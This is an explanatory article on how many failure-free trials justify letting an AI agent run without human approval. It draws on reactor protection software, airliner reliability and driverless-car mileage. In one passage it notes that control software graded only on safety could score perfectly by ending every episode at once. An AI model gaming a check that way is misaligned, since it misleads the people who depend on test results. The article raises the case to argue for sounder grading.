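# How many successes before an autonomous AI behaviour is trusted

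## What a run of successes can show

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, such as reading files, filling in forms and sending messages. A cautious company starts by having a person approve each action. Promotion is the decision to let the agent run without that approval, and the main evidence for it is a record of trials. A trial is one complete attempt at a task, which a grader scores as a success or a failure. The question of how long a record of successes justifies promotion is older than AI. Surgeons and nuclear engineers have also had to judge risk from records that contained no accidents.

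Suppose an agent enters supplier invoices into a company's accounts. Its developers give it three invoices, and it enters all three correctly. They now know that the agent can enter invoices correctly, but they know much less about whether it will get the fourth one right, because an agent that gets half of all invoices wrong would still get three out of three right one time in eight.

### Demonstration, capability and reliability

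A demonstration, meaning at least one observed success, shows that a behaviour is possible but not how often it will recur. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that success on a single query is not enough to conclude that a model has an ability. Their counterexample is an imaginary model, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every next word fragment at random. Whatever answer a real language model gives, UNIFORM has some tiny chance of giving it too, so if one success were enough, UNIFORM could by chance qualify as having almost any ability.

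The obvious fix is to require success across many queries. Harding and Sharadin think this is necessary but not enough. Their example is Kevin, who keeps correctly sorting Ming vases from forgeries. He may be guessing and getting lucky. He may also have seen these vases before and memorised the labels, or he may be separating battered vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. More successes make luck less plausible, but they make the other two explanations no less plausible. The formulas below account only for luck.

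Language models have the same problem. Harding and Sharadin cite work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Three crude shortcuts explained much of the score. One was to say yes whenever the two sentences shared enough words. BERT did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

Their own proposal is that a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions (a prompt, a sampling method), it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model "tries" to add two numbers if adding is the best explanation of its output, and an evaluator can check this by altering the input. A model that answers 57 to 23 + 34 should change its answer when 23 becomes 24, but not when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model told to output 57 whatever the question fails this check. The evaluator discards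 the outputs that fail and measures how often the model succeeds on the rest. In the invoice agent's case, the entry should change when the amount on the page changes, but not when only the typeface does.

A capability is a stable disposition to succeed at a stated rate when given a certain kind of task. Without a stated rate, the definition would again allow UNIFORM. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum success probability to exclude "lucky guesses". The right minimum depends on the behaviour. Harding and Sharadin remark that for something like hate speech, a single instance may be enough to worry about.

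Reliability is the probability of success per trial under the conditions of real use, so the evaluator is not free to choose good conditions. Kevin keeps his skill at identifying porcelain when he is distracted or the light is poor, but an auction house that employs him in a dim room still has to deal with his mistakes. Similarly, someone who runs an agent unattended cannot discard the attempts on which it did not "try". Conversely, an agent that has only memorised its answers lacks the general capability, but it could be perfectly reliable in a setting where it never meets an unfamiliar query. Harding and Sharadin accept that it has a narrower ability in that setting.

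Promotion therefore depends on reliability, and evidence of capability is a poor substitute for evidence of reliability. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Rabanser and colleagues that capability can improve without a comparable improvement in reliability. Two common benchmark scores, pass@k and pass^k, differ in a similar way. The first is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the second is the probability that all k do.

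### The lower bound

Write r for the agent's reliability. If the trials are independent, meaning that one outcome does not change the chances of the next, the probability of n successes in a row is r multiplied by itself n times, or rⁿ. A tester who has just seen a perfect run can ask how small r could be before that run becomes too much of a fluke to believe. At a confidence level of 95 percent, "too much of a fluke" means a probability below 5 percent. The edge lies where

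rⁿ = 0.05, which gives r = 0.05^(1/n).

After three successes out of three, the lower bound is 0.37. This is the smallest success rate still compatible with the results at the chosen confidence level. An agent with a 37 percent success rate gets three out of three about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05), and a worse agent does so less often. Despite its perfect record, the invoice agent could be failing on nearly two invoices out of three.

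Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, derived the same formula for surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. They took published series of appendix and gall-bladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood-vessel injury, and calculated the highest risk compatible with each, which ranged from 0.4% to 12%. The researchers therefore thought it premature, "or even irresponsible", to call an operation the method of choice based on one series.

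A 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand gives a shortcut called the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is nearly −3.

| Successes, with no failures | Lower bound on reliability (95% confidence) | Rule of three, 1 − 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 0% |
| 5 | 55% | 40% |
| 10 | 74% | 70% |
| 30 | 90% | 90% |
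| 100 | 97% | 97% |
| 300 | 99% | 99% |

Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut for more than 30 trials, but it is already close at 20, where it gives a highest failure rate of 15 percent and the exact formula gives 14. It is useless for three trials, where it gives 100 percent.

Somebody planning a test wants the formula the other way round. The number of consecutive successes needed to establish a reliability r is

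n = ln(0.05) / ln(r), rounded up.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that an agent succeeds at least 80 percent of the time takes 14 trials without a failure. The number rises to 29 for 90 percent, 299 for 99 percent and 2,995 for 99.9 percent. Each tenfold reduction in the allowed failure rate requires about ten times as many trials. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, uses the same calculation in its test plan, which requires a few hundred damage-free runs in each test condition to support a claim that an agent does damage in fewer than 1 percent of runs.

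*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence from reliability in a procedure for a buyer, such as a telephone network operator, who must accept or reject a vendor's control software without seeing inside it. The confidence level accounts for the chance that the test sample was lucky, and the required reliability expresses how much risk the buyer will tolerate. The buyer accepts the software only if the highest failure rate compatible with the test results is no more than the tolerated rate. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra successes than raising the required reliability. Establishing 90 percent reliability takes 29 successes at 95 percent confidence and 44 at 99 percent, whereas establishing 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence takes 299.

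A confidence level is also a property of the method. A 95 percent level means that an agent below the bound would have at most a 5 percent chance of producing such a record, not that 95 percent of agents with such a record are above the bound. If a company tests a thousand agents that each succeed half the time, about one of them will score ten out of ten. The calculation gives that agent a lower bound of 74 percent, although its actual reliability is 50 percent.

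The same error occurs when developers pick out a good stretch from a single agent's record afterwards. An agent that succeeds half the time has better than a one-in-three chance of ten successes in a row somewhere in a thousand attempts. The formula applies only to a failure-free run whose start and length testers fixed in advance. Testers who watch the results arrive and stop when the results look good need a different kind of calculation, called a sequential test.

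Requiring a run without failures can also reject good agents. An agent with a true reliability of 99 percent will fail a 29-trial test about a quarter of the time, although the test requires a reliability of only 90 percent. Tests that allow some failures reject fewer good agents but need more trials. They use a general formula that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 and that *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies to AI agents. For a run without failures, this formula reduces to 0.05^(1/n).

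### Laplace's rule and the next trial

Seventy-four percent seems low after ten perfect runs. Most people would give the eleventh run a higher chance of success, and they would be right to.

The Bayesian way to work out those odds starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the reliabilities the agent might have, and updates it with each result. The convenient choice is the beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, its density at r is proportional to r^(a−1) × (1−r)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a+b). Updating it takes no more than counting: a success adds one to a, a failure adds one to b. The prior thus works like a record of a earlier successes and b earlier failures. With a and b both equal to 1 the prior is flat, so that before testing every reliability from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. After n successes and no failures the mean has moved to

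(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the rule of succession in the eighteenth century while considering the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Under this rule, three successes in three attempts give an 80 percent chance that the next attempt will succeed. Ten successes in ten attempts give 11/12, or about 92 percent.

Very little of the gap between 92 and 74 percent comes from the difference between Bayesian and classical statistics. For ten trials and a flat prior, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the Bayesian counterpart of the bound as a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below 23.8 percent. That is a reliability of at least 76 percent, two points above the classical figure. The rest of the gap, from 76 to 92, is the difference between the bottom of the plausible range and its average.

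After ten successes, the average error rate implies about 83 errors over the next thousand invoices, and a manager needs that average to judge whether the next invoice will go through. To rule out a bad agent, the manager needs the edge, which is the highest error rate that ten successes cannot rule out. That rate would produce about 259 errors over the same thousand invoices. The average may be all that matters when errors are minor and easy to reverse, but the edge seems the better guide to promotion when one error can do lasting harm.

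The upper bound on a failure rate can mislead when someone uses it in a further calculation as though it were the average. Winkler and colleagues had a personal reason to notice this, because the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. With that bound, the chance that the child had the disorder came to 1.8 percent. With the average, from a prior that drew on medical experts, it came to 5.3 percent, so the seemingly cautious figure had made the danger look about a third as large.

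Under the flat prior used in Laplace's rule, the probability that a system with n straight successes will also succeed in all of its next n trials is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). For ten successes that is 11/21, or 52 percent. The probability stays above one half but approaches it as n grows, so a long perfect record has only about even odds of being followed by another of the same length.

These estimates all depend on the prior, and the flat prior is less neutral than it looks. Winkler and colleagues compared several priors that statisticians regard as uninformative and found that, after ten trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 23.8 percent. They recommend basing the prior on existing knowledge. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans readable, which caused no serious reactions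 in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent on the risk. A prior centred on the old agent's known risk of 0.15 percent lowers that limit to 0.11 percent. Since both limits use the same 167 patients, the sixteenfold reduction comes from the belief that the new agent probably resembles the old one.

The belief that a new drug will act like an earlier one may rest on good chemistry, but whether a new version of an AI agent resembles the old one is often in dispute. The developer who supplies the prior also usually wants the new version promoted. That is a fair reason to use the classical bound for deciding on promotion and to keep the Bayesian average for forecasting.

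### Four assumptions

Every number above, including Laplace's, depends on four assumptions: the trials are independent, they come from the operational profile (the situations the system meets in real use and how often each occurs), the system does not change, and the scoring is correct. A perfect run does not reveal whether any of these assumptions is false.

Attempts can be completely dependent on one another without the record showing it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a hidden variable, set once for a whole series of attempts, makes them all succeed or all fail. If the variable is favourable 90 percent of the time, each attempt has a 90 percent chance of success, and so does a run of ten successes. If the attempts were independent, that run would have only a 35 percent chance. The ten successes therefore carry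 as much information as one, and the lower bound after one success is 5 percent.

The invoice agent could have a milder version of this problem if its ten runs all took place in one afternoon on the same test account, or if it kept notes from earlier runs. GS and colleagues guard against this by resetting their simulator and drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances before every episode, but an accounts department is harder to reset than a simulator.

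The operational profile matters because an agent rarely has the same success rate on every task. Milletarì and Kundu give an example of an agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time on one task and 80 percent on another. If the harder task makes up three quarters of the work, overall reliability is 35 percent. A test with those proportions reversed would give 65 percent. They write that "more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix", since a longer test would only make the wrong figure more precise.

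Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their version of the step from test to deployment the transport assumption, and say explicitly that the test does not check it. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a 2020 study from the US nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, Bieber and colleagues treat generalisation to untested conditions as the first core challenge in testing autonomous military systems. They argue that the problem is worst when testers cannot see how the system makes its decisions. For systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate, they suggest an approach like the training of medical residents, in which the least risky skill is fielded first, under supervision, while testers record what the system would have done with the riskier ones. Such a record at least comes from realistic situations.

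Milletarì and Kundu's calculations hold for one fixed configuration of model, surrounding software and environment. Harding and Sharadin partly agree, in that they would treat a change to the surrounding software as the creation of a new model once that software is complex enough. On a strict reading, developers who switch to a newer model after 200 of the 299 successes they need must start again from zero. Many changes are surely harmless, but the 200 successes are no evidence that a particular change is.

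Scoring errors can produce false failures or false successes. Harding and Sharadin mention a study by Chen and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between two versions. The later version had formatted its code differently, and the scoring method could not process the new format. Somebody will probably investigate false failures like these. False successes are more dangerous because people have no reason to investigate a perfect record.

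Part of the remedy is a definition of failure without loopholes. GS and colleagues count an episode as failed if the software misses its goal or exceeds its safety limit. With a safety score alone, software that ended every episode immediately would get a perfect result. The grader also has to catch the failures. If it misses half of them, the highest failure rate compatible with a perfect run doubles. After ten successes in ten episodes, that rate rises from 26 percent to 52 percent.

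## Reactor protection software: thousands of tests without a failure

The four assumptions come closest to holding for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. When temperature, pressure or other readings leave the safe range, the protection system must trip the reactor, which means shutting it down and keeping it safe afterwards. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. Demands are rare, the system normally returns to the same starting state after each one, and the right response is nearly always to trip, so responses are easy to grade. Engineers measure the system's quality by its probability of failure on demand, which is one minus the reliability.

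At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in eastern England, the primary protection system runs on software and the secondary system does not. A minister promised Parliament that nuclear inspectors would not let the software operate until the operator had made an acceptable safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). Engineers scheduled tests for the second half of 1992. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes the test rig from Rolls-Royce and Associates.

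The test was meant to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 demands. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) report in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* that the system faced 5,000 simulated demands. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe what is evidently the same test without naming the plant. Bishop and Povyakalo place it in a programme that the regulator required, but Littlewood and Wright write that the utility volunteered it and that the licence rested on qualitative arguments. Littlewood and Wright's account is probably the better one, because one of them took part in the discussions. They do not report the test's result.

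One failure in 1,000 is a modest target for a reactor, but it was acceptable because the plant had several other lines of defence, most importantly the secondary system.

### How many demands

The formula for a run without failures gives the length of the test. To show with 99 percent confidence that the system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, testers need

n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) = 4,603 demands, rounded up.

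The 5,000 demands left a small margin. For one failure in 10,000, the formula gives 46,050 tests. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the same figure in round numbers. It gives a lower figure, about 7,000 tests, for analysts who model the risk of a whole plant and want a best estimate for each part, because they may work at 50 percent confidence.

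IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of programmable electronic systems, sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) estimates how many failure-free demands would support each level.

| Integrity level | Highest failure probability per demand | Demands at 95% confidence | Demands at 99% confidence |
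|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard "highly recommends" statistical testing at level 4. Oddly, the standard does not require anyone to show that the software meets its reliability target, and recommends development methods instead. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which a developer has adequately demonstrated this to assessors.

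Bishop and Povyakalo list the standard's conditions for the calculation, which include three of the four assumptions: independent tests, a mix of demands that follows real use, and a dependable way to detect failures. The conditions also require more than 100 tests and no failures.

To make the reactor test follow real use, engineers first identified types of accident, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, and gave each a probability. They generated each demand by drawing an accident type at random, then details such as the size and location of the break.

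Bishop and Povyakalo show how much a wrong guess about how often each class of demand occurs can affect the bound on a system's failure rate. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand. The rarest class gets only six tests because the testers expect it to make up 0.2 percent of demands. If they are right, the system fails on at most about one demand in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. If the rare class makes up 10.2 percent, the bound rises to 40 in 1,000, because only six tests cover a tenth of the demands. Another 300 tests of that class would lower the bound to about two in 1,000. Adding tests of unusual requests seems worth the small extra effort for an AI agent too, if its developers are unsure how often such requests come in.

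It does not help with conditions nobody has thought of. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a piece of software did not depend on GPS signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

Testers now use failure-free testing on AI systems as well. For example, the acceptance test that GS and colleagues proposed in 2026 for network control software has the same form. But reactor protection software is easier to grade than most AI agents, because nearly every simulated accident should end in a trip, whereas an agent's email to a customer can be wrong in ways that a grader overlooks.

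### Failure rates too low to test

A simulator can produce 46,000 demands, but some software has to meet targets too strict for any test to confirm. The usual requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

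Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait would be about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. Test budgets rarely cover more than ten copies.

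How long testing takes depends on how often the software has to act. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second. If a system received one input a month, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, so the figure is optimistic. Still, protection software can be tested at all only because it rarely has to act. Testers can probably run more demands in a few months than the plant will produce in its lifetime.

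The difficulty remains even when engineers fix bugs as they find them. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system that was repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones cause failures less and less often. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

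The even odds that Laplace's rule gives for repeating a perfect record have a counterpart in hours. Suppose an observer starts from near ignorance and watches a system run for t₀ hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini show that the probability of a further t hours without one is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t),

which is one half when t equals t₀. A thousand good hours justify an even bet on a thousand more, and anyone who wants an even bet on a billion hours has to watch for a billion. A more confident prior shortens the wait, but then the prior does nearly all the work. In one of their examples, the observer wants even odds of surviving a million hours and is willing to test for only a thousand. That observer must more or less believe in the million hours before the test begins.

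### Evidence other than tests

Good engineering could be one source of such a strong belief. Littlewood and Strigini consider the track record of the development method. If all five systems built with a method have been reliable enough, Laplace's rule still gives a one-in-seven chance that the sixth will not be. The rule also assumes that the sixth project resembles the others, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are. ONR nonetheless bases its judgement mainly on evidence of careful production and on independent checks of the finished system, with statistical tests in support.

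Engineers can also add a backup system. If two systems each failed on one demand in 1,000, and their failures were independent, both would fail together on only one in a million, and engineers could establish this without running a million tests. But in experiments with separately written programs, adding a second program helped much less than it would have if failures were independent. Programmers make similar mistakes, and an input that makes one program fail is likely to be hard for the other. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official British study group, concluded that claims of extremely high reliability from complete independence between software systems "are not believable". ONR's guide says that where the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one of them uses a computer, another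 should not. Sizewell B is arranged this way. Two language models trained on much the same text look like a poor substitute for a computer-based system paired with one that doesn't use a computer.

Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification. Littlewood and Strigini expected that better techniques would deal with mistakes in the proofs. Their deeper objection was that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, so if the description leaves out a kind of accident, so does the proof. In 1993 they thought proof did not yet give practically complete assurance for any set of applications, although it might one day for some small, well-understood ones.

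Combining these kinds of evidence helps, and later methods such as conservative Bayesian inference make the combination more rigorous, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a "dramatic improvement". They also discuss designing the surrounding system so that the software does not need ultra-high reliability. British nuclear practice does this by treating one failure in 10,000 demands as the best claim anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. The invoice agent's employer could do the same by sending every payment above a certain sum to a person, so that the agent has to demonstrate less reliability.

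### Tests that allow failures

Testers can also decide beforehand to tolerate k failures in n trials. They need the smallest n at which an agent that only just has the required reliability r would pass at most 5 percent of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × (1 − r)^i × r^(n−i) ≤ 0.05.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. For a required reliability of 99 percent, the formula gives the following tests.

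| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a 99.9% reliable agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The longer tests are just as likely to reject an agent at the 99 percent threshold, but much less likely to reject a good one. The failure-free test rejects one in four agents whose failure rate is only one in 1,000. Allowing one failure adds 174 trials and cuts that to about one in twelve. If trials are easy to run and wrongly rejecting an agent means weeks of unnecessary work, the longer test is probably the better choice.

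The number of failures allowed has to be set before testing starts. Suppose a tester plans 299 clean trials, sees a failure and extends the test to 473, then sees another and extends it to 628. An agent that is exactly 99 percent reliable would pass this procedure about 9 percent of the time, although it would pass each of the three tests on its own no more than 5 percent of the time.

### Retesting after a repair

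For the reactor's target, one failure raises the number of test demands required from 4,603 to 6,636. But a nuclear regulator will not accept a system with a known fault, regardless of the statistics. The engineers have to find and remove the fault, and then somebody must decide what test the repaired software should pass.

Bishop and Povyakalo say the usual practice after a failure is to correct the software and retest it from scratch. This looks strict because it gives no credit for the earlier successes, but Littlewood and Wright object that it also ignores the failure. A failure on the third demand is a reason to doubt the team that built the software, or to suspect that the task is harder than anyone thought. A system that repeats the same test often enough will also eventually pass it, even if nobody fixes anything.

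Their alternative uses the whole test record. Starting from a flat prior, they calculate the total number of demands needed for a 99 percent probability that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The total is 4,602 with no failures, 6,635 with one, 8,402 with two and 10,041 with three. Each classical total is one higher. Because the calculation is Bayesian, it depends on the prior and the results but not on when the testers had planned to stop.

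If the first failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the repaired software must handle another 5,635 demands without a failure. If it comes on the first demand, the software must handle another 6,634. Repeating the original test is too lenient if the failure comes before the 2,033rd demand. Restarting an AI agent's count of successes from zero after a change can also be too lenient.

A failure on the last demand of the original test, however, leaves only 2,033 to go, so bad news late in the test makes the next test shorter. Littlewood and Wright disliked this and proposed a different requirement, based on the probability that the system will get through its next m demands without a failure. After n demands with no failures, that probability is

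(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 4,602 demands without a failure, the probability of no failure is 99 percent over the next 46 demands, but only 82 percent over the next 1,000. If the regulator requires 99 percent over the next 46, the total number of test demands needed rises from 4,602 with no failures to 9,229 with one and 13,855 with two. Under this rule, even a failure on the last demand of the original test leads to a retest of 4,627 demands, slightly longer than the original. The paper recommends this rule for safety-critical systems because people tend to read 99 percent confidence in a bound on the failure rate as near certainty, when there is still a 1 percent chance that the rate is above the bound, possibly far above.

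Both versions assume that the repaired software is exactly as reliable as it was before. This is cautious in that it gives the repair no credit, but it ignores the possibility that the repair introduces a new fault, which could be of any size. Littlewood and Wright admit that their model does not cover this. ONR handles the problem separately from the statistics. When independent checks reveal a significant number of faults, the operator must search the whole production process for similar errors and then repeat enough of the checks on the corrected system.

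The omission matters more for AI agents. Engineers who correct a line of protection software can analyse what else the line affects, but developers who retrain a model to stop one kind of error know much less about what else they have changed. The early failure is also still a reason for caution about the task and the team.

### Trying until ten in a row

A common informal rule is to run an agent until it succeeds ten times in a row, then trust it. This restarts a very short test from scratch after each failure, often without fixing the agent first.

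The average wait is easy to derive. Let E(k) be the expected number of trials until the first streak of k successes. To get there, the agent must first reach a streak of k − 1, which takes E(k − 1) trials on average, and then make one more attempt. With probability r that attempt succeeds and the wait is over. With probability 1 − r it fails, and the agent has to start again from nothing. So

E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − r) × E(k), which gives E(k) = (E(k − 1) + 1) / r.

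Starting from E(0) = 0 and applying this k times gives

E(k) = (1 − r^k) / ((1 − r) × r^k).

For r = 0.8 and k = 10 the result is 41.6.

| Reliability | Chance of succeeding in the first ten trials | Average number of trials until ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 2,046 |
| 70% | 3% | 115 |
| 80% | 11% | 42 |
| 90% | 35% | 19 |
| 99% | 90% | 11 |

An agent that fails one time in five would pass a fixed test of ten trials only about one time in nine. Under the informal rule, the same agent is certain to pass eventually, usually within an afternoon if each trial takes a few minutes. Even an agent that fails half the time passes in about 2,000 trials, which an automated test rig might complete overnight.

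Retrying until a streak appears is a much smaller threat to a long test. The 4,603-demand test is meant to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. By the same formula, a protection system that fails twice that often would need about five million demands on average to complete 4,603 in a row without a failure. A streak of ten is much easier to reach by retrying, so its value depends on how many trials came before it. The 80 percent agent fails about eight times on average before it completes ten in a row, and the informal rule does not count those failures.

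## Driverless cars: miles driven before the human leaves

Driving does not divide into separate, easily counted demands as reactor tests do, so engineers who assess driverless cars usually treat each mile as a trial and count a crash, an injury or a death as a failure. Nearly all miles are uneventful, and the worst failures are so rare that a small fleet can have a perfect record simply because it has not driven far.

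### How many miles without a death

In 2013, 32,719 people died in crashes on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher.

If deaths occur independently at an average rate of λ per mile, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The probability of no deaths in n miles is then e^(−λn). Setting this to 5 percent gives

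n = −ln(0.05) / λ = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles.

The rule of three applies to driving, with miles in place of trials. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 55 cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. The same test takes fewer miles for more frequent failures, about 3.9 million for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

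The 275 million miles only show that the cars are no worse than people, and only if nobody dies. Suppose the cars' true death rate is 20 percent below the human one. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the cars about 43. The gap of 11 is only just large enough to rule out chance at 95 percent confidence, because the count of 43 could easily vary by that much (1.645 × √43 is about 11). With H for the human rate, the distance needed is

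n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))².

The gap between the two counts grows in proportion to the miles driven, but the chance variation grows only with the square root of the miles, so any real difference will show if the cars drive far enough. After 5 billion miles, the cars have only an even chance of passing. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80 percent chance takes 11 billion miles, and that showing an improvement of 5 percent instead of 20 would take 215 billion.

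These very large figures apply to cars that are slightly better than people. A test can also allow some deaths, as in the reactor case. For example, 578 million miles with at most two deaths would show a death rate below that of human drivers. Cars with a fifth of the human death rate would pass that test about 87 percent of the time.

The human benchmark also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles became safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone. They recommended simulation, pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

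### California's three stages

California makes companies test with a driver in the car, then without one, before they can deploy, which mostly means offering rides or vehicles to the public. The current rules date from April 28, 2026. They require 50,000 miles at each of the two testing stages for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

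The adopted text, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires companies to drive these miles throughout the "operational design domain", meaning the roads, weather and other conditions for which they designed the system. This is close to an operational profile, but it doesn't include how often each condition occurs. At each stage, truck companies can drive up to 400,000 of the miles in other states.

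Under the Poisson formula, these distances can establish little, even if nothing goes wrong. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| Test miles | Highest crash rate compatible with no crashes | Multiple of human crash rate | Multiple of human death rate, if nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (one stage, cars) | 1 per 16,700 miles | 32 | 5,500 |
| 100,000 (both stages, cars) | 1 per 33,400 miles | 16 | 2,750 |
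| 1,000,000 (both stages, trucks) | 1 per 334,000 miles | 1.6 | 275 |

An average human driver would drive 50,000 miles without a reported crash about 91 percent of the time. A car that crashed ten times as often would still do so 39 percent of the time. Companies applying to deploy driverless cars must report collisions, hard braking and occasions when a car became stuck, but the rules do not require a failure-free run.

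The minimum mileage is better at revealing frequent faults than rare ones. A fault that occurs on average once in 10,000 miles has a more than 99 percent chance of appearing within 50,000. For much rarer faults, the DMV has to rely on the safety case, as the nuclear inspectors did. The state's 2018 rules relied on manufacturers to certify that they had tested their vehicles and were satisfied the vehicles were safe, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). The new rules keep that certificate and add the safety case and the minimum mileage. They also let the DMV revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk", but the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech notes that they do not define the term. Robotaxi companies face separate California Public Utilities Commission requirements, which Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open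 Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes as unchanged.

### Waymo's record

Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, using police reports and state mileage data. It leaves freeways out of the human figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where it drives most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent that nobody reports to the police.

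The counts below follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are based on the Poisson distribution and don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
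| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These intervals are narrow enough to rule out luck, but the improvement varies by type of crash. There were 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 7 involving pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, presumably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

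The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, separately studied about 50 million miles. Companies must report scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore, so the Institute's researchers first judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 percent of 736 reports on automated vehicles qualified, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. By that standard, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, close to the company's own figure.

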